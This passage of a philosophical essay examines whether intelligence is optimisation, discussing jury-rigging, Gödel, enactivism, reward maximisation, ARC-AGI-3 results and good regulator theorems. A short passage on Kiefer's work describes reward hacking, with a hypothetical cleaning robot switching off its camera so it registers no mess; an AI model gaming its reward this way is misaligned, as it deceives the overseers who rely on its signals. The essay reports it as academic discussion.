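Step 7 needs its own argument, which Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) offer in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. A screwdriver is for tightening screws, but people also use it to open tins of paint, wedge doors open and scrape putty off windows. Roli and colleagues claim that the number of uses is indefinite rather than infinite, because new uses keep appearing as people acquire new goals, skills and materials, so nobody could list them all in advance.

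One also cannot deduce one use of an object from another. An engine block can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store bottles of wine in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners. Someone who knows that it makes a good paperweight cannot deduce from this that it will open a coconut. Roli and colleagues call this sort of improvisation jury-rigging. Another of their examples is stopping a leak in the ceiling with a cork, a rag soaked in wax and duct tape.

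Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm works by deduction from a fixed ontology, the set of objects and properties its programmers supplied. It can combine these in surprising ways, as a child can combine Lego bricks. But if the child also has sticky tape and a cutter, there is no longer a fixed list of parts or of ways to join them. Roli and colleagues conclude that algorithms can't jury-rig, that some of what organisms do is beyond any computer program, and that artificial general intelligence is impossible for machines of the present kind.

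They are right that one use doesn't follow from another, but several uses can follow from the same properties. They concede that a program could discover the coconut trick if it knew that the engine block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such corners breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. None of these facts is about using engine blocks on coconuts. A program that describes 1,000 objects by 20 properties each stores 20,000 facts. With general rules about what each of 1,000 tasks requires, it can assess a million pairings of an object with a task, or about 500 million if it combines two objects for each task, without anyone having to list the successful ones.

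Roli and colleagues would say that these uses were already implicit in the program's premises. They write that finding a predefined opportunity doesn't count as discovering anything. Used this way, "implicit" covers every success a program could have, so no experiment could count against the claim. They partly acknowledge this difficulty when they grant that it may be impossible to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing by observation. They reply that their theory of organisms explains more.

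The step from "cannot be listed" to "cannot be computed" also fails on the ordinary meaning of "computable". Alan Turing proved that no single program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. That result depends on there being infinitely many cases. For any finite set of cases, there is a program that contains the right answers in a table. People will only ever use screwdrivers in finitely many ways, so some program would print a complete description of those uses. Nobody could write that program today except by extraordinary luck, because nobody can foresee all the uses, but they are still computable.

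Roli and colleagues give another example, in which a robot must open a coconut using only an engine block. The robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it wouldn't know that this matters, and it gets no signal that it is making progress until the coconut breaks. They conclude that it could succeed only by blind luck. This shows that the task is difficult, but a program can also try things at random. A crow with a new kind of nut also gets no signal of progress until the nut breaks. If the crow does better because it has broken other things before, a robot could benefit from experience in the same way.

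### Gödel's theorem

Both papers compare their conclusion to a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. According to the theorem, any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and that a program can list leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable. Jaeger and colleagues ask whether it is surprising that the large world escapes complete formalisation, given that mathematics does too. The analogy is reasonable, but it isn't a proof, because nobody has stated axioms for the large world from which a similar theorem would follow.

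The theorem also limits algorithms less than the comparison implies. Given a suitable set of axioms, a program can write down the unprovable statement that Gödel's method constructs and add it as a new axiom. The larger set has its own unprovable statement, which the program can also add. Roli and colleagues say that one can always extend a formal model to cover a new behaviour, but that the process never ends. In arithmetic, a program can carry out each extension, so an endless process can still be algorithmic.

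Anyone who uses Gödel's limit to separate organisms from machines would have to show that organisms escape it. Roger Penrose, whom Roli and colleagues cite, has argued that mathematicians escape it because they can see that the unprovable statement is true. But the statement is true only if the axioms are consistent, and mathematicians have no general method for checking consistency.

The biologist Robert Rosen tried to give a mathematical argument about life. He drew a diagram of processes that produce one another and proved that a system organised this way has no largest model. Roli and colleagues note that other researchers have since modelled the diagram with a recursive program. In their reading, Rosen meant only that any given model will always leave out some behaviours. That seems true of non-living things too. If a screwdriver has indefinitely many uses, no formal model captures everything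 about it, but nobody infers that screwdrivers have an ability that computers lack.

### Features that nobody listed

In *Thoughts on paper “How Organisms Come to Know the World”*, a reader with no technical background asked whether the point of learning systems isn't that nobody has to list the uses for them. Whether a system can go beyond its designers' list depends largely on its input. Roli and colleagues describe a riddle in which the "sum" of a row of digits is the number of closed loops in their shapes. By this rule 8096 comes to 5, because the 8 has two loops and the other digits have one each. A program that receives the digits only as numbers can't discover the rule, since the number eight, unlike the written digit, has no loops. A program that receives a photograph of the page could discover it, even if its designers never thought of loops, because loops affect the pixels.

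Roli and colleagues answer that a neural network's ontology is still implicit in its algorithm and training data, and that its designers choose what it has to improve at. The point about ontology is correct, but it also applies to animals. A tick's senses limit what it can respond to, and the tick didn't choose them. If such implicit limits ruled out real discovery, they would rule it out for crows and people too. The point about designers is better, but it concerns goals rather than the framing of problems.

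Simulated evolution provides some evidence for their view. In a program called Avida, digital organisms compete and reproduce, and some have evolved into predators and parasites. Roli and colleagues say that such simulations always get stuck at some level of complexity. A digital organism can exploit a new food source only if the programmers defined something as food.

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to connect real transistors into circuits, and rewarded circuits whose output oscillated. One circuit succeeded by acting as a radio receiver. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and picked up signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own oscillation. The algorithm had no variable for radio waves and no description of an aerial. This is strong evidence against the claim that an algorithm can't exploit a causal property missing from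 its ontology. It also suggests that Avida's limits come from its closed, simulated environment at least as much as from its being an algorithm.

### Language models with the wrong tools

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, tested language models on a task similar to the screwdriver example. They wrote 20 problems in which the usual tool was missing. In one, the options for carrying water without a glass were a plate, a fork, a swimming cap and an irrelevant object. Plates and forks often appear alongside glasses in text, but the swimming cap is the best container, so a model that relied on which words go together would tend to choose badly.

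In their second experiment, 296 people and several models attempted the problems in one of three versions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25 per cent with four options and 11 per cent with nine.

| | Four options | Nine options | Four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o, assessing each option first | 86.0 | – | 83.0 |
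| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assessing each option first | 81.0 | – | 59.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 35.3 | – |

The models' explanations are as informative as their scores. In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 often rejected the swimming cap on the grounds that its purpose is to keep water out. GPT-4o's explanation was that a waterproof cap turned upside down will also keep water in. GPT-4o chose a wig to sweep the floor every time, because hair resembles bristles, while GPT-3.5 never did. Both did badly at cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. They rejected a ruler as not sharp enough, but 80 per cent of people realised that it would go through a cucumber. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this kind of knowledge may be hard to get without handling things.

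These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the limits of current ones. But the scores are high enough to make the claim that "algorithms cannot jury-rig" look wrong. The models inherited a human ontology from text that people wrote, as Roli and colleagues might point out, but people also learn most of what they know about wigs and brooms from other people. A more serious limitation is that each problem stated the goal and listed the objects, so the model only had to find an unlisted use for one of them, which is just part of framing a problem.

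### Games without instructions

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes a set of games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but is not told which patches of colour are objects, what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. People can solve all the games. To rule out success by luck, the designers checked that programs pressing keys at random for up to a million steps never finished a level after the introductory one.

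The score compares the number of actions a player uses with the number that people need on their first attempt. A score of 100 per cent means doing at least as well as the human baseline on every level. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the best frontier model scored 0.51 per cent at the launch in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78 per cent in July.

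Those scores don't establish that machines can't frame problems. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI attributed them partly to a test setup that discarded the model's reasoning after each step and cut off older parts of the game. An agent that can't remember its earlier guesses will struggle to improve them. *DiG-bench* (2026), which compares play with and without the rules, includes a game that remained unbeaten even with the rules supplied, so failure at such games isn't always a failure to discover the rules.

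By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent with an adapter.

How the models play is more relevant to the regress than their scores. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game, with symbols for the objects it had identified, their positions and the moves it planned. In another setup, where it could write its own code, it began a maze game with a program for finding its way. It later added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols, and wrote another to check its predictions against what it saw. It expanded its working description of the game as it found things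 the old one left out.

Zeng and colleagues made this a deliberate procedure. In their system, a language model first decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties to track. It then writes a program that predicts how these will change, and revises the program when the predictions fail. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the system scored about 99 per cent on the public games. The procedure treats framing as a task whose results can be tested, and it doesn't have to compare all possible frames because the language model's training gives it a starting point.

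Jaeger and colleagues could object that these games are small worlds. The number of possible screens, 16⁴⁰⁹⁶, is enormous but finite, and the designers wrote down every rule. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. But the player doesn't have the designers' list, so a game that is a small world to its designer can at first be a large one to the player, who has to solve the problem of relevance. The games can't test whether a player could do this in a world for which nobody could have a complete list.

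### Relevance as a method

A different group of researchers has treated relevance realization as a recipe. Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026), in *Realize What Matters*, cite both Vervaeke's 2012 paper and Jaeger and colleagues, and use their ideas to design R3CON, a system that answers questions about large collections of documents. It works in stages:

1. A language model summarises what each document contributes to the question.
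2. It reads each document again in the light of the summaries of all the others, and writes a new summary.
3. It decides how to organise the information, for example as a table or a hierarchy, and fills in that structure from the documents.
4. It uses the summaries and the structure to answer the question.

Their main example asks whom Dracula kills in Bram Stoker's novel, which consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. One cutting mentions a corpse tied to a ship's wheel but doesn't reveal that it is the captain's. The ship's log records that the captain planned to tie his hands to the wheel. The system reads everything twice because the cutting is more informative once the system has read the log.

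On the CorpusQA test, R3CON answered 70.6 per cent of questions correctly, while the best of nine rival systems using the same or a similar-sized model answered 50.8 per cent. On the Loong test, it scored 37.4 per cent against 29.0. Without the first two stages, its scores fell to 52.6 and 24.0 per cent, so working out what is relevant accounts for much of its advantage. It also avoids a regress, because its programmers told it to make two passes, which is usually enough to work well.

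Someone else gives R3CON its question and its documents, so it frames a problem only in a limited sense. Jaeger and colleagues also allow that algorithms can imitate parts of relevance realization, and deny only that an algorithm could capture all of it. This makes their position hard to refute, but also weaker. If programs can pick out what matters in games and documents that are new to them, the remaining claim is that any given program will miss something in some situation, which is presumably also true of any given person.

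### Why mathematical discoveries count for less

Roli and colleagues also say that mathematical insight isn't algorithmic. They quote Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem and compared his research to stumbling around in dark rooms until he found each light switch. AI systems have since solved major open problems, in some cases with new ideas. This is very strong evidence against Roli and colleagues' claim about mathematics.

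Proving a conjecture that humans posed is weaker evidence about framing in a large world. The mathematician already has the goal, the axioms and the rules of inference. A program could in principle list every string of symbols in order of length, check whether each one is a valid proof, and eventually find any proof that exists, however original. The list is far too long to search blindly, so finding a proof takes great skill at choosing where to look. A leaking ceiling can't be handled this way, because no one has specified the permitted moves and no checker can confirm that a repair will last the winter. Deciding which conjectures are worth proving is more like framing, but proving a given conjecture doesn't test that ability.

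### What kind of process framing is

High scores don't show how a model frames a problem. A model that treats the blue squares in a game as walls might be comparing several possible descriptions, which would be a kind of optimisation, though one that starts from a limited set of candidates the model didn't choose. It might instead be applying a habit from its training in a single step. That would not be optimisation, even though training adjusts the network to reduce its errors, because optimisation can produce something that doesn't itself optimise, such as a car.

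Step 6 of the regress argument therefore holds in a modest form, since no agent can have chosen all its frames by comparing them with alternatives. This is a real objection to the idea that intelligence is nothing but calculation over a state space. It is less of a problem for Yudkowsky, who counts natural selection as an optimisation process and so can say that an earlier optimisation process supplied the frame.

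Revising a frame also requires a standard. The kitchen robot needed to distinguish chipped plates from whole ones only because broken plates counted as a failure. If its job had been to produce as many fragments as possible, the same observations would have led it to seek out the chipped plates. In the games, the designers decided what counted as winning, and R3CON's users decided what it should find out. The machines learned which features mattered for meeting standards that people had set.

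## Where an agent's goals come from

People decided that the kitchen robot should produce clean plates, but nobody gave a squirrel or a bacterium its goals. The expected-utility formula can't explain where such goals come from, because it starts with a value *U*(*s*) for each outcome. Enactivists think the formula leaves out what makes something an agent. In their view, an organism has to keep producing itself, so some things are good or bad for it whatever anyone else wants.

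Weinbaum and Veitas make the most direct case that defining intelligence by reward leaves out where an agent's goals come from. They point out that an environment doesn't literally hand out rewards. Some situations are better than others only relative to an agent's goals, so the definition presupposes an agent that already has some. A universal goal covering every possible aim wouldn't help, because whatever the agent did for some aims, such as getting plates clean, would work against others, such as keeping them dirty.

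People choose an artificial agent's goals, and they have to keep doing so. *Reward is not enough* notes that when a parakeet or a toddler joins the household, someone must check that a kitchen robot's rules still work.

### How a cell acquires a standard

The enactive answer begins with autopoiesis ("self-production"), an idea the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s. *Patterns of Life* (Varela, 1997) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network and separate it from its surroundings. For example, a bacterium's chemistry makes its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals together.

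Varela, Maturana and a colleague simulated a minimal version in 1974. Particles of raw material and a few catalysts moved at random on a grid. The raw material turned into links, which joined into chains and later decayed. Some chains closed into loops that raw material could enter but catalysts couldn't leave. New links therefore formed inside the loop and could mend gaps left by decay.

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, distinguish processes, such as the flow of blood, from constraints, which act on a process but stay the same while it lasts. The heart and blood vessels are constraints because the flow of blood doesn't use them up. They wear over months and years, and the body repairs them with oxygen and nutrients that the blood delivers. The heart and vessels therefore help to maintain each other. A set of constraints that depend on one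 another for their maintenance has closure, even though food, heat and waste pass in and out.

Closure requires more than a cycle. Clouds produce rain, which feeds the rivers and lakes that produce clouds, but Mossio and Bich (2014) argue in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* that this is only a chain of transformations determined by external conditions. They leave open whether simpler physical systems could constrain themselves as organisms do.

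The argument from self-production to goals has five steps:

1. A cell's parts are always decaying, and its own activity replaces them.
2. This activity can fail, and then the cell dies. A stone, by contrast, doesn't have to do anything to go on being a stone.
3. Some events therefore help the cell to continue and others hinder it.
4. This provides a standard by which things are good or bad for the cell, and the standard comes from the cell's own organisation.
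5. A cell that can detect such differences and act on them has goals of its own.

Not all enactivists argue this way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some later varieties of enactivism set aside or challenge the original theory's core assumptions.

### Why sucrose is food

Varela's main example is a bacterium swimming towards a higher concentration of sucrose. A scientist can describe how sucrose affects the membrane, how thick the liquid is and how the bacterium's tail beats, all without mentioning food. Varela calls the surroundings described this way the "environment", and the surroundings as they matter to the bacterium its "world". Sucrose is food only in the bacterium's world, because the bacterium metabolises it to keep itself going. This world still depends on regularities in the environment, since sucrose has to form a gradient and cross the membrane before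 it can feed the bacterium. For Varela, then, a world arises from the relation between an organism and its environment, and is not a separate reality.

Suppose a bacterium needs 10 units of energy a minute to move and replace its parts. It takes in 7 units a minute where sucrose is scarce and 12 where sucrose is plentiful. If it starts with a reserve of 30 units, it will die after ten minutes in the poor region, but its reserve will grow by 2 units a minute in the rich region.

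If a mutation disables the enzyme that breaks down sucrose, the bacterium still swims up the same gradient, but sucrose is no longer food for it. A different mutation might leave the metabolism intact but make the bacterium swim the wrong way, so that it starves even though sucrose is still food for it. What is good for the bacterium therefore depends on its metabolism, not on where it tends to go. This account has an advantage over definitions of a goal as whatever a system moves towards, because those definitions imply that the second mutant's goal is to starve.

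Thompson (2011) argues that minimal self-production isn't enough for step 5. A chemical system that only makes and repairs its own boundary either lasts or falls apart, but it can't respond when it gets closer to falling apart. A bacterium can, because it registers how fast the sucrose concentration is changing and alters its direction accordingly, and for the bacterium more sucrose is better than less.

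Whether sucrose feeds a given bacterium depends on both the sucrose and the bacterium, just as whether a person can climb a step depends on both the person and the step. Enactivists add that the outcome matters to the bacterium. Their argument is weakest where it goes from "sucrose keeps the bacterium going" to "sucrose is good for the bacterium". Oxygen keeps a candle flame going, but few people would say that it is good for the flame.

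*A Matter of Time* (2026) accepts that persistence is too weak a test, since flames, hurricanes and thermostats can all be stable. It instead requires an organisation that is precarious, regenerates itself from within and is "normatively tied" to its own continued existence. Requiring internal regeneration helps because it excludes flames, which don't make their own wicks. But requiring a normative tie assumes the normativity that needs explaining.

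Maturana and Varela, who founded the theory of autopoiesis, held that autopoietic systems have no goals, and Varela insists that "no teleology is implied". Mossio and Bich think this was a mistake because it hides the difference between organisms and everything else. The two sides largely agree about what cells do, so part of their disagreement is about what to call a goal.

### Reward is enough

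In 2021 four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took almost the opposite approach. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They worked within reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase the total of the rewards it receives:

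*G* = *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ

A squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger would need a range of abilities, including remembering where it buried its nuts and bluffing to protect them from thieves. The robot that pursues cleanliness would also need a range of abilities.

Silver and colleagues suggest that an agent might develop intelligence by pursuing almost any goal. They imagine one that gets a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might need to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and found a company. They conclude that the ability to generate intelligence may often be "orthogonal" to the goal. If so, a theory of intelligence needn't explain where goals come from. They do sketch an explanation for animals, in which natural selection accounts for the newborn brain and learning from internal rewards accounts for much of what develops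 later.

In the formal model of reinforcement learning, the agent is only the part that makes decisions, and everything else, including its body and the source of its rewards, belongs to the environment. A squirrel's empty stomach is therefore outside the agent. This makes every goal external by definition, but only because of where the model draws the boundary. Enactivists draw it around the whole animal, which puts hunger inside. Wherever the boundary is drawn, they have a point that squirrels have hunger because they need food to survive, whereas a pebble collector has no comparable need for pebbles.

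### What reinforcement learning shares with enactivism

Richard Sutton, one of the four, has since taken up the enactivists' point. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask whether an agent evaluates its own behaviour, and whether the standard comes from the agent itself. They answer roughly as follows for different kinds of system.

| System | How it evaluates its behaviour | Source of the standard |
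|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | It relies on labels from people | People |
| Symbolic planning | It checks whether stated conditions hold | People |
| Feedback control | It tracks its distance from a target | People |
| Reinforcement learning | It adds up rewards over time | People |
| Learning from curiosity | It rewards itself for learning | Partly the agent |
| Living organism | It responds to threats to its survival | Its own organisation |

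Control and reinforcement learning differ in how they handle delayed effects. Suppose the kitchen robot can scrub a burnt tin now and get it 60 per cent clean, or soak it for an hour and get it completely clean. If its reward each hour is the fraction of the tin that is clean, scrubbing earns 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 over four hours, while soaking earns 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A controller that only reduces the current dirt would scrub. A reinforcement learner can learn that soaking is better, although engineers also build controllers that plan ahead.

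Rafiee and Sutton see this as a real similarity to enactivism, because the agent learns from its own experience how well it is doing. But people still write the reward function. Even an agent that rewards itself for learning follows a rule somebody chose, and Rafiee and Sutton conclude that no artificial system yet has full autonomy in the enactive sense.

They also say that large language models can't evaluate their own outputs without an external signal. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's play in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where the model devised its own test of its predictions, although the evidence for or against them came from the screen.

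### Survival as an objective function

A defender of optimisation can add survival to the formula, and Silver and colleagues list survival time among the rewards a squirrel might maximise. Suppose the bacterium earns one point for every minute it is alive. If it stays in the poor region, it earns 10 points before it dies. If the rich region is six minutes away, it uses at most 18 of its 30 units getting there and earns 60 points in the first hour. A survival maximiser would therefore swim up the gradient, as the real bacterium does.

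Mossio and Bich offer a reply in their criticism of older theories of self-regulation. Those theories define a system's goal as the range within which it keeps some variable, such as temperature. This definition doesn't distinguish a range that a designer chose from one that the system must stay within to keep existing. A survival reward likewise describes what the bacterium achieves without explaining why survival is the standard.

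A robot that earns a point for every minute its battery is charged will learn to return to its charger. If an engineer reverses the sign of the reward, the robot will learn to run its battery down just as skilfully, and it will be succeeding by its new reward function. But the bacterium that swam the wrong way was failing, because reversing its movements didn't change what it needed. This is good evidence that the robot's and the bacterium's standards of success have different sources, but it gives no reason to think that the robot is less intelligent.

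A machine that had to repair itself and make its own parts would be a harder case. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent would mean protecting its battery, its hardware or what it has learned. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes views ranging from strong enactivism, which requires a metabolism, to positions that allow artificial forms of self-maintenance.

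Kiefer (2025) argues in *On the possibility of deep alignment* that ordinary software can't have motives of its own, however well its objective function imitates life. Living things use random fluctuations in their parts, whereas engineers design digital computers so that fluctuations don't disturb the program. He thinks this lack of real motivation explains reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot might switch off its camera so that it registers no mess.

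Reward hacking is poor evidence that an AI system lacks real desires, because people do something similar. Sexual pleasure evolved because it led to offspring, and people use contraception to have the pleasure without the offspring, but we don't conclude that they lack real desires. Kiefer's physical distinction may still be important, but it needs other support.

### Whether evolution sets the goals

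Natural selection explains why bacteria swim towards sugar, so it might seem to have given them that goal, much as an engineer gives a robot its goal. Many biologists explain purpose this way. They say the heart is for pumping because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce.

Mossio and Bich answer that selection presupposes organisms that can already maintain themselves. They also object that a history of selection belongs to a whole lineage and doesn't capture what an individual is doing now. A bacterium that a chemist assembled from atoms, for example, would have no ancestors, but it would still starve without sugar. Selection also has no purposes for the bacterium to serve, so comparing selection to an engineer is misleading.

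Enactivists have more difficulty explaining reproduction. Laying eggs does nothing to maintain Uexküll's tick, who dies afterwards. Varela regards reproduction as added to the basic organisation of life, since an organism must exist before it can reproduce. That is true, but it doesn't explain why laying eggs should be one of the tick's goals. An enactivist could treat mother and offspring as parts of one self-maintaining system, but that system would closely resemble the lineage biologists appeal to. Natural selection explains why the tick should lay eggs better than self-maintenance does, though self-maintenance explains well why she should feed.

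### Aims that shorten life

People go on hunger strike, climb dangerous mountains and smoke. If all norms came from the need to stay alive, these actions would be failures, but a hunger striker who gives up and eats may feel they have failed by eating.

Enactivists can reply that a person is more than a metabolism. Varela allows that organisms have many kinds of identity, and Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) say that later work on autonomy extends, and perhaps departs from, the theory of autopoiesis. If any network of activities that sustain one another is autonomous, a political commitment could be one. A hunger strike might then preserve the striker's identity as a campaigner while destroying their body.

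This reply fits the hunger striker fairly well, but it raises two problems. Smoking also sustains itself, because each cigarette helps to bring on the craving for the next. If every self-sustaining pattern sets its own standard, a cigarette is good by the standard of the habit but bad by that of the smoker, and the theory has to explain which standard counts. The reply also weakens the case against machines, since the activities that sustain an identity no longer have to be metabolic.

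Reward theorists have a similar problem. *Reward is not enough* argues that a typical innovator can expect little or no reward, and that most criminals would earn more over a lifetime by doing something else. Reward theorists can add a sense of calling to the innovator's rewards, but then it becomes hard to say what innovators are maximising. An enactivist who finds a new identity behind every self-destructive act is making the same kind of addition.

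### Goals that form along the way

Weinbaum and Veitas propose open-ended intelligence as an alternative to looking for a single source of goals. In this process, goals, and even the boundary between agent and environment, gradually take shape. They ask what it means to become intelligent, and give the example of babies, who learn to talk even though nothing they say is clear at first. Two agents may also meet without knowing each other's goals, and develop new goals as they interact.

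Suppose two children are throwing a ball to each other. One starts counting the catches, and soon they are trying to reach twenty, a goal neither had when they began. A reward theorist could say that they were maximising enjoyment throughout and that reaching twenty was just a means to it. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain where the enjoyment comes from. As with the framing of problems, the explanation has to end in something the agent didn't choose.

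Weinbaum and Veitas trace goals back to a process that begins without agents or objects. They admit that their concept "can never be spoken of clearly", which makes it difficult to test. It is easier to accept the more modest claim that people acquire many of their goals through what they do. This also explains a hunger striker's politics better than metabolism does.

### Having goals and acting intelligently

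In *Intelligence involves intensionality*, Zipoli Caiani (2022) gives two conditions for intelligent behaviour. It must have a purpose, so switching on a light by accidentally leaning on the switch doesn't count. It must also be flexible, as when someone pouring a drink adjusts to how full the bottle and the glass are. Neither condition depends on who chose the purpose; a lawyer, for example, can be brilliant in pursuing a client's aims.

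An agent can therefore have goals of its own without acting very intelligently, or act intelligently without having goals of its own. On the enactive account, a bacterium has its own standard of success but few ways of meeting it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better at Go than any human by pursuing a goal that people set, scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The enactivists could be right about where norms come from, and intelligence could still be optimisation. Weinbaum and Veitas would disagree, because they count forming goals as part of intelligence. People value the ability to form worthwhile goals, but an agent can lack it and still be very good at achieving the goals it has.

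The origin of goals bears more directly on the one-world claim. If Varela is right, a world without organisms could contain sucrose but no food, and would contain no problems to solve. But once an agent has a goal, much of what it has to deal with doesn't depend on where the goal came from. A pebble collector on a beach needs to know when the tide will come in, whether the collector is a robot following a reward function or a child who likes pebbles.

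## What successful action forces an agent to know about its environment

A pebble collector could predict the tide from a world model or just watch the water. The roboticist Rodney Brooks favoured watching. "The world is its own best model", he wrote, because it is always up to date and contains every detail. The website A History of AI describes Genghis, a walking robot weighing less than a kilogram that Brooks built in twelve weeks. Brooks was arguing against the assumption that AI needs "an objective model of the world", in which every object has a counterpart inside the agent. A historical article titled *Intelligence without Representation*, like Brooks's best-known paper, quotes these words and his later remark that critics often thought he opposed representation altogether.

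If Brooks was right, an agent could succeed without containing much information about objective reality. Several researchers have tried to prove the opposite.

### Good regulators and doorstops

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that any good regulator has to be a model of the system it regulates. A regulator keeps some outcome steady despite disturbances. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as it becomes less predictable.

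Suppose the kitchen robot works on a ship and carries a tray of glasses. If it always leans the opposite way to the floor's tilt, the tray stays level and the entropy is zero. If it leans at random and spills the glasses half the time, the entropy is one bit. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem, the simplest regulator that minimises entropy must be a "homomorphic image" of the system, which is roughly a simplified copy. When the robot keeps the tray level, its leans copy the floor's tilts in this sense.

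The title claims more than the theorem proves. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem covers only regulators that aren't "unnecessarily complex". A robot that sometimes bends its knees and sometimes its hips might keep the tray just as level, but its movements would no longer simply copy the tilts. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that even a constant response can count as a model. If the tray hangs from a swivel that keeps it level, the robot does best by doing nothing, however the floor tilts. Low entropy also doesn't require success, since a robot that drops the tray every time has a perfectly predictable outcome.

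Virgo and colleagues prove a more general theorem by changing what counts as a model. An observer chooses a "good set" of situations, and the agent is a good regulator if, from some starting points, it and its environment stay in that set for ever. For example, a thermostat might have to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heating off at 23 degrees and on at 21. Once this cycle starts, the heating is on only at 21 or 22 degrees and off only at 22 or 23.

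An observer can therefore interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 21 or 22 degrees when the heating is on, and at 22 or 23 when it is off. These "beliefs" also update correctly. If the room is at 21 or 22 and the heating stays on for another minute, the room must then be at 22 or 23, and the sensor reading determines which. Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator can be interpreted this way, including one that can't observe its whole environment.

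Even a doorstop can be interpreted as having a model of its environment. It has only one state, so its only "belief" is that the door is in the set of good states and will stay there. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model is trivial, and contrast it with the beliefs of a detective, which change as he interviews witnesses and rules out suspects. They also say that a model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, because the observer decides where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and how it does it. This resembles the argument that agency depends on a frame of reference, although they add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

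Their theorem also covers an organism that regulates itself, for example by keeping its own temperature steady, though the model is still of its environment. They suggest a link with enactivism, in which the good set would contain all the states in which the organism still exists. But a doorstop also continues to exist, so keeping something steady is too weak a requirement to refute Brooks.

### How to read probabilities off behaviour

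Richens and colleagues require the agent to achieve many different goals. Their environment consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of at least two actions, and the probability *P* that a given action in one state leads to another state. The agent can see the current state and eventually get from any state to any other. The probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, and don't change over time.

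A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent must achieve now, at the next step or eventually. "Get to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step" has two sub-goals, so its depth is 2. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as cleaning the kitchen and then the living room, or the other way round. Its depth is the length of the longest alternative. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ for goals up to depth *n* if its chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and a perfect agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

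The proof uses either-or goals that work like bets. Suppose that scrubbing a burnt pan for a minute gets it clean with probability 0.7, and that the cook keeps burning it again. The robot gets the following goal, for some number *k*:

- **Either** turn on the light first, and then get the pan clean in at most *k* of the next five attempts,
- **or** turn on the radio first, and then get it clean in more than *k* of them.

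The robot's first action reveals which alternative it is betting on. The chances of success are:

| *k* | At most *k* clean | More than *k* clean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 84% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 83% | 17% |

A perfect robot turns on the radio for every *k* up to 3 and the light from 4 onwards. Someone who sees it switch at 4 can estimate the probability of getting the pan clean as 4/5, or 0.8. The true value is 0.7, so the estimate is rough, but it uses only the robot's first actions. A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 might switch at 3, because a 47 per cent chance is about 89 per cent as good as a 53 per cent chance. The estimate would then be 0.6.

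More attempts give a better estimate. With *N* attempts, the average number of successes is *NP*. Richens and colleagues use a form of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its average, to prove that the switch comes within √(*NP*(1 − *P*)/(1 − δ)) of *NP*. Dividing by *N* gives the error in the estimated probability. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for returning to the burnt pan and scrubbing it and one for the result. The signal at the start adds one more, so *n* = 2*N* + 1. Writing *P̂* for the estimate, the result is

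|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

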